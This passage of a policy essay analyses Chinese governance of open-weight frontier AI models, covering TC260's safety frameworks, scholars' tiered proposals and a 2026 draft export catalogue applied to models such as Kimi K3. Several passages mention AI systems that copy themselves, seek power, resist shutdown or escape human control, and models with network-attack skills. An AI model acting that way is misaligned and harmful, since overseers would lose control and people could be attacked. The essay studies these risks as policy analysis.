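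Translation can also make a statement sound more committed to safety than it is. In the official English, Xi said that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". Sheehan points out that the original Chinese uses the stock phrase 发展与安全并重, which gives equal weight to development and security. (His own translation, "equal emphasis on safety and security", looks like a slip.)

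The meaning of "controllable" (可控) has changed. According to Sheehan, officials in the 2010s used it for a vague idea of national control over AI technology, including the underlying hardware and software. Explicit references to humans losing control of AI appeared in the early 2020s, and officials now also use the term for industrial systems that go wrong. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing for DigiChina, says it also covers political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology.

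"Loss of control" (失控) is somewhat narrower. Arcesati believes Xi first applied the term specifically to AI in the July speech, though he had raised the danger in January in a closed discussion of future technologies. She thinks the term probably refers to AI systems going wrong, but doubts that China's leaders share foreign AI safety researchers' fear that a very capable system might pursue goals its makers did not intend. She notes that an essay in the Party's main theoretical journal the day before the speech seemed to favour a broader idea of human control, which includes preserving people's own judgement.

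Xi's phrase about keeping AI "always under human control" is less ambiguous. Sheehan identifies it as the standard Chinese wording for humanity's control over AI as a whole. So Xi endorsed the principle that matters for loss of control, but he did not connect it with open weights.

### Binding rules

Webster notes that China's generative AI rules contain the same formula, "equal emphasis on development and security". The formula does not specify what an official should do when a model is good for development but bad for security. Sheehan and Singer find that, in practice, China's binding AI rules have been driven by control of political content, with privacy, discrimination and effects on jobs playing a smaller part.

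A rule on chatbots with human-like personalities shows these priorities. It took effect on 15 July 2026, the day before Moonshot announced K3. ASPI reports that a platform hosting such chatbots must submit a security assessment once they have more than 100,000 monthly users, and that the Shanghai branch of the internet regulator has already shut down 14,000 of them. The regulator wants to stop chatbots from encouraging dependency or self-harm and from endangering national security. No published rule seems to have required a similar assessment for K3's weights.

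The national standard *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025. As its title indicates, it covers services, not downloaded weights. CSET, which translated the standard, doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter measures while Chinese companies are competing so fiercely and replacing their models so quickly.

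### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The fullest official discussion of open-weight risk comes from TC260, a committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) that writes many of China's AI standards. TC260 published its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. Neither version is binding. DataGuidance's *China*, a legal summary, describes the first as a general risk assessment and guide, not a law or a national standard. The official announcement of the second, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, classifies it as a technical document of the committee.

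TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* already took catastrophic risk seriously in 2024. It warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also warns about AI that finds and exploits software flaws automatically, and about future systems that copy themselves, seek power and try to seize control from humans. It lists this last danger under "ethical risks", after discrimination and changes to the social order.

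China's official guidance in 2024 mentioned open source only as something to encourage. A passage on supply chains recommended sharing AI technology on open-source terms, and the guidance warned elsewhere that foreign export restrictions could cut China off from chips, software and tools. It therefore treated open source as a way to make China more secure. That supports the strategic reading, although the same guidance also warned about biological weapons.

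They don't seem to have considered how openness would affect their own safeguards. To prevent the manufacture of weapons of mass destruction, they recommended better tracing of how people use AI systems. They also said that service providers should keep the right to cut off anyone who misused a product, and that developers should be able to roll back commercial versions. None of these measures works once someone has downloaded a model. Only the advice to keep sensitive weapons data out of the training material still helps after a model is published.

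In a little-noticed line of the first version, TC260 also wrote that companies providing AI models and algorithms abroad should comply with export controls. It did not say whether publishing weights counted as providing a model abroad. Brand and Lambert report that in October 2026 the Commerce Ministry proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad.

TC260 published version 2.0 in September 2025, after DeepSeek had released R1. China Daily (2025) reports that the preface attributes the update partly to breakthroughs "beyond expectation", including reasoning models and efficient open models that make AI much easier to deploy. Sheehan and Singer call the new version the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models. The two risks TC260 identified are that defects in an open model can spread to everything other developers build on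 it, and that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'".

The second risk, that criminals could retrain open models, is close to what worries foreign critics. The only remedy Sheehan and Singer found was a recommendation to strengthen the assessment of how security flaws spread from foundation and open-source models, which they call unsatisfying. It addresses the first risk, the spread of those flaws, much better than the second. A developer could follow the advice, find no flaws that would spread, and still publish a model that criminals could easily retrain.

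Version 2.0 is also more detailed on catastrophe. In the English text, "loss of control" also refers to losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. An appendix lists human control first among the principles for trustworthy AI, and the drafters recommend circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. In an official explainer quoted by Sheehan and Singer, the law professor Hong Yanqing called the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes because it brought existential risk into policy considerations. But a developer's one-click control does not reach copies on other people's computers. TC260 had warned about both open models and uncontrollable AI, but had not worked out how open release makes an uncontrollable AI harder to stop.

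The new version also introduced a system for grading risk. It has five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. The grade depends on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. A developer can measure intelligence before publishing a model's weights, but can only guess at the other two factors. Nearly every open model will look safe if graders assume ordinary uses, but the strongest ones may not if graders assume the worst possible use.

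### Scholars' drafts and the three tiers

Some legal proposals would benefit developers of open models. In March 2025, a group led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) released version 3.0 of a model AI law. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, Article 21 would let developers train open-source models on copyrighted material from the internet unless the creators opted out. The draft also defines open-source AI and would protect companies from copyright liability under certain conditions.

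These concessions concern copyright, so they are weak evidence of how Zhou's group views catastrophic risk. The draft would keep a licensing system for high-risk applications, and it added protection for employees who report serious dangers or falsified safety assessments. Cheung and Wang also count Zhou among the scholars who favour tiered governance of open models. Wanting generous rules for ordinary open models is consistent with wanting strict ones for the most powerful. But the model law has no official standing. It came out of a CASS research project, no legislature or ministry requested it, and its full title has always called it an expert draft for suggestions.

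The most specific scheme for open models came from Chen Bing of Nankai University in May 2026, at a roundtable convened by the Supreme People's Court's Intellectual Property Court. Cheung and Wang describe three tiers:

- Developers of basic and general-purpose open-source technology would file it with regulators.
- Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
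- Core technology bearing on national security would in principle stay closed, or developers could open it only in a limited way and within strict bounds.

Chen's scheme would keep most open models available and give the state a formal say over the strongest. A model such as K3 would probably belong in the middle tier, where a company would need official clearance before publishing the weights. The criteria for the top tier are less clear. "Core technology bearing on national security" could describe a model that helps people make pathogens or one that designs advanced chips. Export controls suit the chip model better, because they keep technology away from foreigners, whereas a model that helps people make pathogens would be dangerous in Chinese hands too.

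In an article in a journal of science and technology management, Huang Li proposes a negative list that would ban the release of models that could aid biological or chemical weapons or reveal system vulnerabilities. This proposal has the least authority behind it, but it is easier to interpret because it defines the banned models by the harm they could do. The list can't be explained as protection for Chinese industry, since it would stop Chinese companies from publishing competitive models that contain no commercial secrets.

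The idea of tiers has spread beyond legal scholars. On 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV explained the reasoning behind tiered control to a general audience, according to Cheung and Wang. Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie had made a related argument a year earlier. In a People's Daily article that The Strategist quotes, he described open and closed source as the industry's "two legs", which together would help the ecosystem develop and safeguard national security.

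An April 2025 report by Alibaba and a standards institute under the industry ministry took a milder approach. It argued that licences for open AI models might need to restrict use more tightly than ordinary open-source software licences do, depending on what a model can do. Concordia AI found no discussion of catastrophic risk in the report's safety chapter.

### Cheap talk or the first draft of a rule

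A sceptic can dismiss much of this as empty talk, because Beijing gives up nothing by speaking of risk while the releases continue. The objection is strongest for Xi's speech. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk compared it with Xi's 2017 Davos address, which presented China as open for business. He recalled that within weeks Beijing was putting economic pressure on South Korea. Xi also had a diplomatic reason to mention danger in July. Lu points out that a country that wants to lead the world on AI has to show foreign audiences that it understands their concerns.

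But Xi had used much of the same language at home. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's 24 top officials, held a study session on AI. The published summary has the same list of monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and Concordia AI believes it was the first Chinese government text to mention "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI. Ten days earlier the minister of state security had discussed the risks of AI in an essay for Party readers. The government would have had less reason to raise these risks at home if it were only performing concern for foreigners. However, according to Concordia AI, neither text singles out open models.

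Framework 2.0 is harder still to dismiss. TC260 released it during China's own cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations meetings the following week, which Sheehan and Singer take as a sign that it was mainly for domestic use. The contributors also included Alibaba, which publishes open models and had nothing to gain from an official warning that such models help criminals, so its involvement probably makes the warning more credible.

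Technical guidance in China can also turn into rules quickly. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risk. Wording can also move from advisory documents into statements by China's top leadership. Sheehan believes the line about keeping AI under human control first appeared in a 2021 document by expert advisers to the science ministry. Two years later it was in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative.

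The sceptic can fairly reply that the guidance covered nearly thirty risks, and Beijing acted first on labelling, which also helps it police information. China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI also dealt mainly with forbidden content, Sheehan reports, though it covered data security, cybersecurity and tampering with models too. Technical guidance therefore shows which rules Beijing might write, but officials may adopt only those that serve political control.

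Biology is the clearest example. In March 2025, researchers at a think tank under the science ministry warned that people could use AI to design toxins or optimise a pathogen's spread, and recommended a register of institutions working on dual-use technology. Concordia AI observed at the time that, apart from TC260's framework, Chinese regulations and standards had barely addressed the combination of AI and biology. Scholars' proposals deserve even less weight. Geopolitechs wrote in September 2025 that much of the academic debate on AI governance seemed to have limited influence on policy.

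These texts make it plain that TC260's drafters believe in catastrophic risk, and the drafters work for the regulator that would be the natural choice to test models before release. It is much less certain that the leadership agrees with them about open weights, since Xi has never publicly connected open weights with catastrophic risk. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expected his speech to lead to more testing for dangerous capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Unlike anything in the speech, either step would require Beijing to give something up.

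## What Beijing did in 2026 as the models grew stronger

In October, three months after Xi's speech, his government proposed export controls on China's strongest AI models. Officials had talked in early summer about limiting open models as well as closed ones, but under the draft a company would have to do little more than file a form to publish weights.

### Mythos and the July talks

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two people familiar with the government's discussions who said the authorities were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against Chinese interests. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360, said China needed its own Mythos. Chinese companies set out to build one, according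 to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), also from Reuters.

Officials who fear an American weapon will want better defences and stronger Chinese models, but they may see no reason to keep Chinese weights private. If they had mainly feared criminals, they would have had more reason to worry about an open Chinese equivalent than about Mythos, because anyone could download the Chinese model, while Anthropic chose who could use Mythos.

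Some officials did speak of prevention more generally. At a press conference in June, Zhou Haibing, a vice minister at the National Development and Reform Commission, summarised Xi's message on AI safety. He promised that China would "manage and control risks, strengthen prevention efforts", in ChinaTalk's translation, and explore cooperation on AI oversight. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights the same month, and no official publicly objected.

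By then the Commerce Ministry was meeting AI companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Reuters reported the talks on 7 July. Two of its sources said the participants had discussed limits on the most advanced models, both closed and open, and the talks also covered unreleased models. Officials raised possible new rules on who may fund Chinese AI start-ups. They had not settled the scope of any limits, which might apply only to future models.

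Two days later the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington national security institute, published *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), in which its analyst Jack Burnham argued that Beijing was caught between an open-source strategy that spreads Chinese models worldwide and the hacking abilities of the most advanced ones. That is plausible, but the Reuters sources had described a fear of Mythos, an American model, and a wish to stop leaks of Chinese technology, without saying that officials feared Chinese models.

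Burnham also wrote that the proposed controls included simple licences for weaker models and closer monitoring for stronger ones. Reuters attributed a similar scheme to the legal experts' roundtable in May and could not find out how the ministry's own restrictions might work.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 nine days after the Reuters report and published the weights later that month. Beijing's permission for this release reveals a little more than its permission for earlier ones, because officials had been discussing limits on open models only weeks before, and some of them must have thought of stopping a release like K3. But Reuters did not name Moonshot among the companies at the meetings, and nobody has reported that officials discussed K3 itself.

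The day after Xi's speech, Tan (2026) observed in a Straits Times column, *China wants the world to use its AI*, that Beijing was tightening its control of advanced technology while Xi promised to promote Chinese open-source models abroad. At that point, nobody outside the government could tell whether Beijing would restrict the best open models or promote them.

### What the ministries proposed

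On 16 October, the Commerce Ministry and the science ministry proposed 40 additions to the export catalogue, China's list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence (Announcement 48, 商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The ministries would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26.

The magazine writer 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, set out the technical limits in detail. The main AI provisions are as follows.

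- **Large models.** A company needs a licence to export the core technology of a model that meets any one of three tests: at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations of computing, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the ten most capable models in the world. A model trained on what the state classes as "important data" also needs a licence. A company may not export one trained on "core data", the more sensitive class.
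- **Agents.** These are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. A licence is necessary for technology that can reliably break a job into 20 or more steps, coordinate 60 or more agents at once, or choose among 200 or more outside tools. High-performing agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work may not leave China.
- **Hacking.** The ministries would prohibit the export of AI technology that generates malicious code and keeps altering it. AI that helps people find software flaws would need a licence.
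- **Hardware.** Companies would need a licence to export certain designs for AI chips and the fast connections that join chips into large clusters.

The ministry's spokesperson explained the exceptions the same day in a Q&A, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Hosted access does not count as an export of model technology, so foreigners can keep using Chinese models through apps, websites and APIs. The controls do not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. Companies that want to open-source AI technology in future can get an automatic licence, which the spokesperson said would basically let them export as soon as they had filed (即报即出). The spokesperson did not explain on what grounds officials might refuse one.

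This is much milder than the legal experts' scheme from May, which would have kept the most sensitive models closed or inside China. According to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account in China's state media, government departments began preparing the draft in the first half of 2026 and consulted research institutes, industry bodies and leading companies. Two lawyers who took part said the AI provisions kept changing as the industry developed, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns and suggestions.

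The draft was therefore under way before K3 was released, so K3 cannot have prompted it. Mythos might have, though "the first half" of the year also includes the months before Anthropic announced it. The companies' influence may help explain why open release ended up so lightly controlled. Xi's July speech may also have settled the matter, since a ministry would hesitate to restrict open source after he had praised it in front of foreign governments.

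### Registration before export

The ministries began asking for information before the catalogue was final. From 16 October until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register on a government website before exporting any listed technology. The requirement covers sales of technology to foreign owners, licences for use abroad, transfers of control to foreigners, and other cases that the ministry specifies. It also applies to exports already under way. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

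The announcement does not mention open release among these cases. But an open licence permits people abroad to use Chinese technology, and companies evidently took the duty to register to cover it. Yuyuan Tantian reported that by 22 October DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. The whole process took less than a week. The account does not name the technology or explain which company did which, but the release may have been DeepSeek's small V4.1 Flash 1017 model, which was published that month.

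The main items a company must report to China's Ministry of Commerce are the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value of the deal. These items are suited to tracking technology sales to foreign companies, but they fit an open release badly because the model is free and anyone with an internet connection can receive it. They do not include results from tests of a model's hacking or biology capabilities, so officials can learn from them that a model is about to become public, but not how dangerous it is.

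The announcement also allows companies to export technology that the ministries intend to prohibit, provided they register it. A company that had built a malicious-code generator could in principle have registered and exported it before the ban took effect, unless another law forbade it. The ministry might well have intervened. Still, officials who thought the danger was immediate would have had reason to impose the prohibitions at once and consult on the rest.

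Public comment closed on 15 November. It is unconfirmed whether the ministries have since adopted a final catalogue, which may be stricter or looser than the draft.

### How the rules apply to K3 and to a stronger model

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it meets the size test whatever its ranking. But the exemption for public technology applies because Moonshot published the weights in July. The exemption presumably covers only what Moonshot made public, so the company would probably need a licence to sell its unpublished training methods to a foreign buyer.

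荣 works through three other models in the same way. K3.1 Pro, which came out later, is also worth adding.

| Model | Test it meets | Weights public by 16 October? | Position under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, Moonshot | Size | Yes | Outside the controls |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, Alibaba | Size | Yes | Outside the controls |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Top ten, by 荣's account | Yes | Outside the controls |
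| ERNIE 5.0, Baidu | Size | No, closed model | Licence needed to install it on servers abroad |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot | Size | No, published in November | Registration before release |

Of the five models, only Baidu's ERNIE remains subject to licensing, even though Baidu keeps its weights private, which makes the model harder to misuse. This makes more sense if the ministries want to protect technology that foreigners do not yet have than if they want to reduce danger, although restricting weights that people around the world have already copied would achieve little.

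Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights while the registration rule was in force, so it should have registered first. It is not publicly known whether it did, because Yuyuan Tantian's account appeared before the weights. Officials had feared an American model of Mythos's class in the summer, but in November they let a Chinese company give away a model that matched Mythos 5 in the British tests.

Suppose that Moonshot trains a stronger model, K4, with 3 trillion parameters and better hacking skills than any open model, and that the draft has become law unchanged. Moonshot could sell hosted access to K4 worldwide without a licence. It would need only an automatic licence to run K4 on its own cloud servers abroad, because the spokesperson classed such arrangements as relatively controllable. If a bank in Frankfurt wanted K4 on its own servers before the weights were public, Moonshot would need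 an ordinary licence, and officials could ask questions or refuse.

Publishing K4's weights for everyone, including the bank, would again need only an automatic licence. Moonshot could thus give the model to the whole world more easily than it could install it for one customer whose name officials know. A government that wanted to encourage open release would write the rules this way, but one that wanted to keep K4 from rivals or feared misuse would not.

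One provision might stop K4's release. The ministries would prohibit exports of AI that generates malicious code, which a model with K4's skills could certainly do. The automatic licence would not help, because companies cannot get a licence for prohibited technology. Read broadly, the ban would end open release for every strong programming model, including K3.1 Pro's successors. The ministries almost certainly don't intend this, since they promised to encourage open source, and more likely have specialised attack tools in mind. But officials could still read the ban broadly to stop a dangerous release without changing the law.

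### What the provisions are for

The controls could serve to keep Chinese technology from rivals, to prevent misuse or to prevent loss of control. The table rates how well each provision fits each aim.

| Provision | Keeping technology from rivals | Preventing misuse | Preventing loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI that generates malicious code | Partly | Well | Poorly |
| Licence for AI that finds software flaws | Well | Well | Poorly |
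| Licence for the largest and highest-ranked models | Well | Partly | Partly |
| Controls on models trained on sensitive data | Well | Poorly | Poorly |
| Licence for advanced agents | Well | Partly | Partly |
| Ban on agents built for defence and core government | Well | Partly | Poorly |
| Licence for chip designs and cluster connections | Well | Poorly | Poorly |
| Ban on certain methods of modifying pathogens | Partly | Well | Poorly |
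| No licence for hosted access | Well | Well | Partly |
| Automatic licence for open release | Poorly | Poorly | Poorly |

Rivalry explains more of the provisions than any other motive. A chip design would help a foreign competitor but not someone planning a biological attack. The top-ten test also looks like a measure of competitive value, because a model drops out of the top ten when others overtake it, even though it can do as much harm as before. The spokesperson promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they were no longer advanced. An official concerned mainly with harm would wait until they were no longer dangerous, which may be much later.

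A model's size is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. On questions about dangerous pathogens, DeepSeek's small V4.1 Flash did as well as the much larger K3. An official worried about biology would need a test of biological knowledge, and none of the three tests for models measures that.

The ministries did address biology elsewhere. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that they proposed banning exports of technology for genetically modifying disease-causing microbes, or for enhancing their traits by passing them repeatedly through hosts or cell cultures. Someone might use these methods to make a pathogen more dangerous. Officials evidently recognise the risk in laboratory techniques, but they have not applied the same caution to AI models that could explain them.

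The ban on malicious-code generators is the best evidence of concern about misuse. The ministry's spokesperson said that such technology could be used against critical infrastructure, defence and core government systems, and that in the hands of "non-state actors or malicious entities" it could endanger both China and humanity. The concern therefore extends beyond American hackers to criminals and terrorists who get hold of Chinese technology. However, China gave up little by imposing the ban, because few legitimate customers want a malicious-code generator. Stopping a popular general-purpose model would have been a much larger sacrifice.

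Hardly anything in the export catalogue appears aimed at loss of control. The limits on agents measure autonomy, which matters if an AI system is to escape human control, but none of the published tests covers deception, self-copying or resistance to shutdown. This is weaker evidence of neglect than it may seem, because an export rule only controls where a technology may go. An uncontrollable system would be just as dangerous in China as abroad, so a government that feared one would have to regulate training and use at home.

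The automatic licence for open release fits China's wish to win users and influence abroad, but none of the three aims. The same is true of a promise, in the questions and answers, of extra help for technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded in July.

### Human control, and what Beijing paid for

On 16 October the ministry said it wanted to ensure "that AI remains under human control", in the English version quoted by the Associated Press (Chan, 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*). The Chinese wording repeats Xi's phrase from July. Taken alone, the phrase suggests that officials had loss of control in mind.

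The context suggests a different meaning. The phrase comes at the end of the passage about malicious code and the people who might obtain it. The spokesperson had also used the word for loss of control, 失控, earlier, when explaining why China was regulating exports of AI, biomedicine and solar technology together. Solar panels can't act on their own, so there the word must mean that sensitive technology spreads beyond the state's control. The spokesperson did later mention the spread of AI and loss of control over it as two separate risks that countries should face together, so the ministry may also have in mind AI itself escaping human control. But the draft contains no measure against that.

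Other measures in 2026 had greater consequences for China than a press statement. The clearest case is Manus, a start-up founded in China whose AI agent attracted wide attention in spring 2025. That summer it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, and in December the American company Meta announced that it would buy it for more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it, and in August Manus said it was independent again. According to Rong, the case pushed Beijing towards the October draft, which covers changes of ownership as well as sales of technology.

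In early June the government also issued regulations on overseas investment, effective 1 July, that tightened control of deals involving Chinese technology and data. The Straits Times carried a report that China had extended travel curbs to top AI talent at private companies. Founders who cannot sell to a foreign buyer may find it harder to raise money, and researchers who cannot travel freely may prefer to work elsewhere.

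Beijing's willingness to make these sacrifices is good evidence that it cares about keeping AI companies, people and technology in China. But none of the sacrifices makes a model safer. An engineer who stays in Beijing can still publish weights that someone in Manila uses to attack a hospital, and Manus is no less dangerous under Chinese ownership than under Meta's.

These actions show how Beijing behaves when it is really worried about something leaving the country. It opened an investigation within two weeks of the Manus deal and reversed a sale worth billions, but it has taken no comparable action over the release of a model's weights. This does not prove that the concern about misuse is insincere, since a government can pursue both aims, and blocking a sale is a natural response to the loss of a company but not to a cyberattack.

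State media described the draft mainly in the same terms. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quoted analysts who stressed national security and the outflow of core technologies. Yuyuan Tantian named data security, sensitive uses and computing infrastructure as the three main targets of the AI rules, leaving out the malicious-code ban and human control. Either the ministry exaggerated its concern about misuse for foreign readers, or the commentators chose themes that would appeal to a domestic audience.

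Cooperating with the United States was another demanding way for Beijing to offer reassurance. According to AsiaOne, the two governments have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and in September they set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents involving advanced AI. The channel was easy to create, but using it would mean admitting an embarrassing failure to a rival. It shows that officials think a serious AI incident is possible, but not whether they connect such incidents with open weights.

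### The case Beijing makes for open weights

Yuyuan Tantian also argues that open release can be compatible with safety. Training a leading model may take tens of thousands of chips, but testing one takes far fewer. Once the weights are public, research institutes, small companies and foreign governments can look for dangers themselves, build tools to fix them and reproduce one another's findings. The account claims that American policy is based on the assumption that AI is safe only if a few companies control it.

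This argument has some merit, as CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and Hugging Face's use of the model showed. But most of the benefits come after release, when it is too late to withdraw a model that fails a test. If testing is as cheap as the account suggests, the ministry could also require a test before it grants an automatic licence. The argument is a good defence of openness, but it does little to justify a form with no questions about what the model can do.

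### How the forecasts have fared

In July, before the draft appeared, four ChinaTalk writers gave probabilities for the newsletter's three scenarios for how Beijing would treat a Chinese equivalent of Mythos. On average they gave 45% to staged access that begins with ministries and trusted companies, about 33% to an open release with minimal intervention, and about 23% to secrecy. Their estimates varied widely. Jordan Schneider gave staged access 65% because he thought an open release would harm a security state that had no wish to share its hacking tools. Irene Zhang gave secrecy 45%, citing China's record of hiding strategic projects such as its early nuclear weapons programme.

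If K3.1 Pro counts as a Chinese Mythos, the outcome was closest to open release with minimal intervention. Aqib Zakaria had thought that as likely as staged access, and had moved towards it after Moonshot launched K3 without any fuss. The others had all ranked it second. But K3.1 Pro is an imperfect test, because Moonshot had deliberately weakened its hacking skills and the British comparison with Mythos 5 covered only three simulated networks. Zhang's forecast is also very hard to refute, because a ministry with a secret model would not announce it, and she would also expect the public release of a weaker one.

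*The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, predicted on 1 October that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. Two weeks later Beijing had drafted the legal basis for closing them, but a month after that the strongest Chinese model was free to download. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China had expected two steps, a rule about publishing and a test for dangerous capabilities. The draft contains only the publishing rule, which is hardly strict.

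Catherine Thorbecke wrote in The Straits Times that Beijing can stop open releases but is not doing so now. Her judgement holds up better, though she had the advantage of writing after the draft came out. An automatic licence is a restriction that officials have chosen not to use. They can stop granting it automatically for models above a certain level much faster than they could write a new law, and every company that publishes weights now knows this.

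Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that the draft could be a response to Western countries' controls on AI and other key technologies. The spokesperson likewise said that China was following international practice. In June, American officials had restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's hosted models. China's draft has no equivalent restriction, because it exempts hosted access altogether. Both governments' measures leave out open weights, which are the hardest for either government to take back.

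### What each reading has to change

People who believe that Beijing is indifferent to catastrophic risk can no longer say that it will never restrict access to its best models. Nor can they easily explain the bans on malicious-code generators and on methods of modifying pathogens, which bring China little commercial advantage. They still have a strong argument, because officials had six months to think about Mythos, consulted widely, and produced a registration form that records the buyer and the price. The most defensible version of their view is that officials fear attacks on China and the loss of Chinese technology but pay little attention to what foreigners might do to one another with Chinese weights.

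The strategic reading needs the least revision. It explains why Beijing keeps a tight hold on the chips, data, companies and people needed to make models, yet treats open release generously, since open models win users abroad. Its supporters had reason to expect that a government with an advantage to protect would restrict open weights, and the top-ten test would let Beijing do so later. But they have to accept that some of the draft is about harm. It would also count against their reading if the ministry used the malicious-code ban to block a profitable and popular model.

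The measured-risk reading correctly predicted that Beijing would acquire the power to stop a release before it needed to use it, and that it would restrict the most dangerous technology first. But it also predicted more official testing as models improved, and the draft catalogue requires none. The release of K3.1 Pro, which can attack networks about as well as Mythos 5, is harder to reconcile with this reading. Either officials examined the model and judged it safe enough to publish, in which case their threshold is much higher than most supporters of this reading assumed, or they did not examine it. Supporters could argue that officials relied on Moonshot's filtering as a safeguard, but the filtering removed only a little of the model's hacking ability. Their case would be much stronger if the final catalogue made the automatic licence conditional on an evaluation with the safeguards removed.
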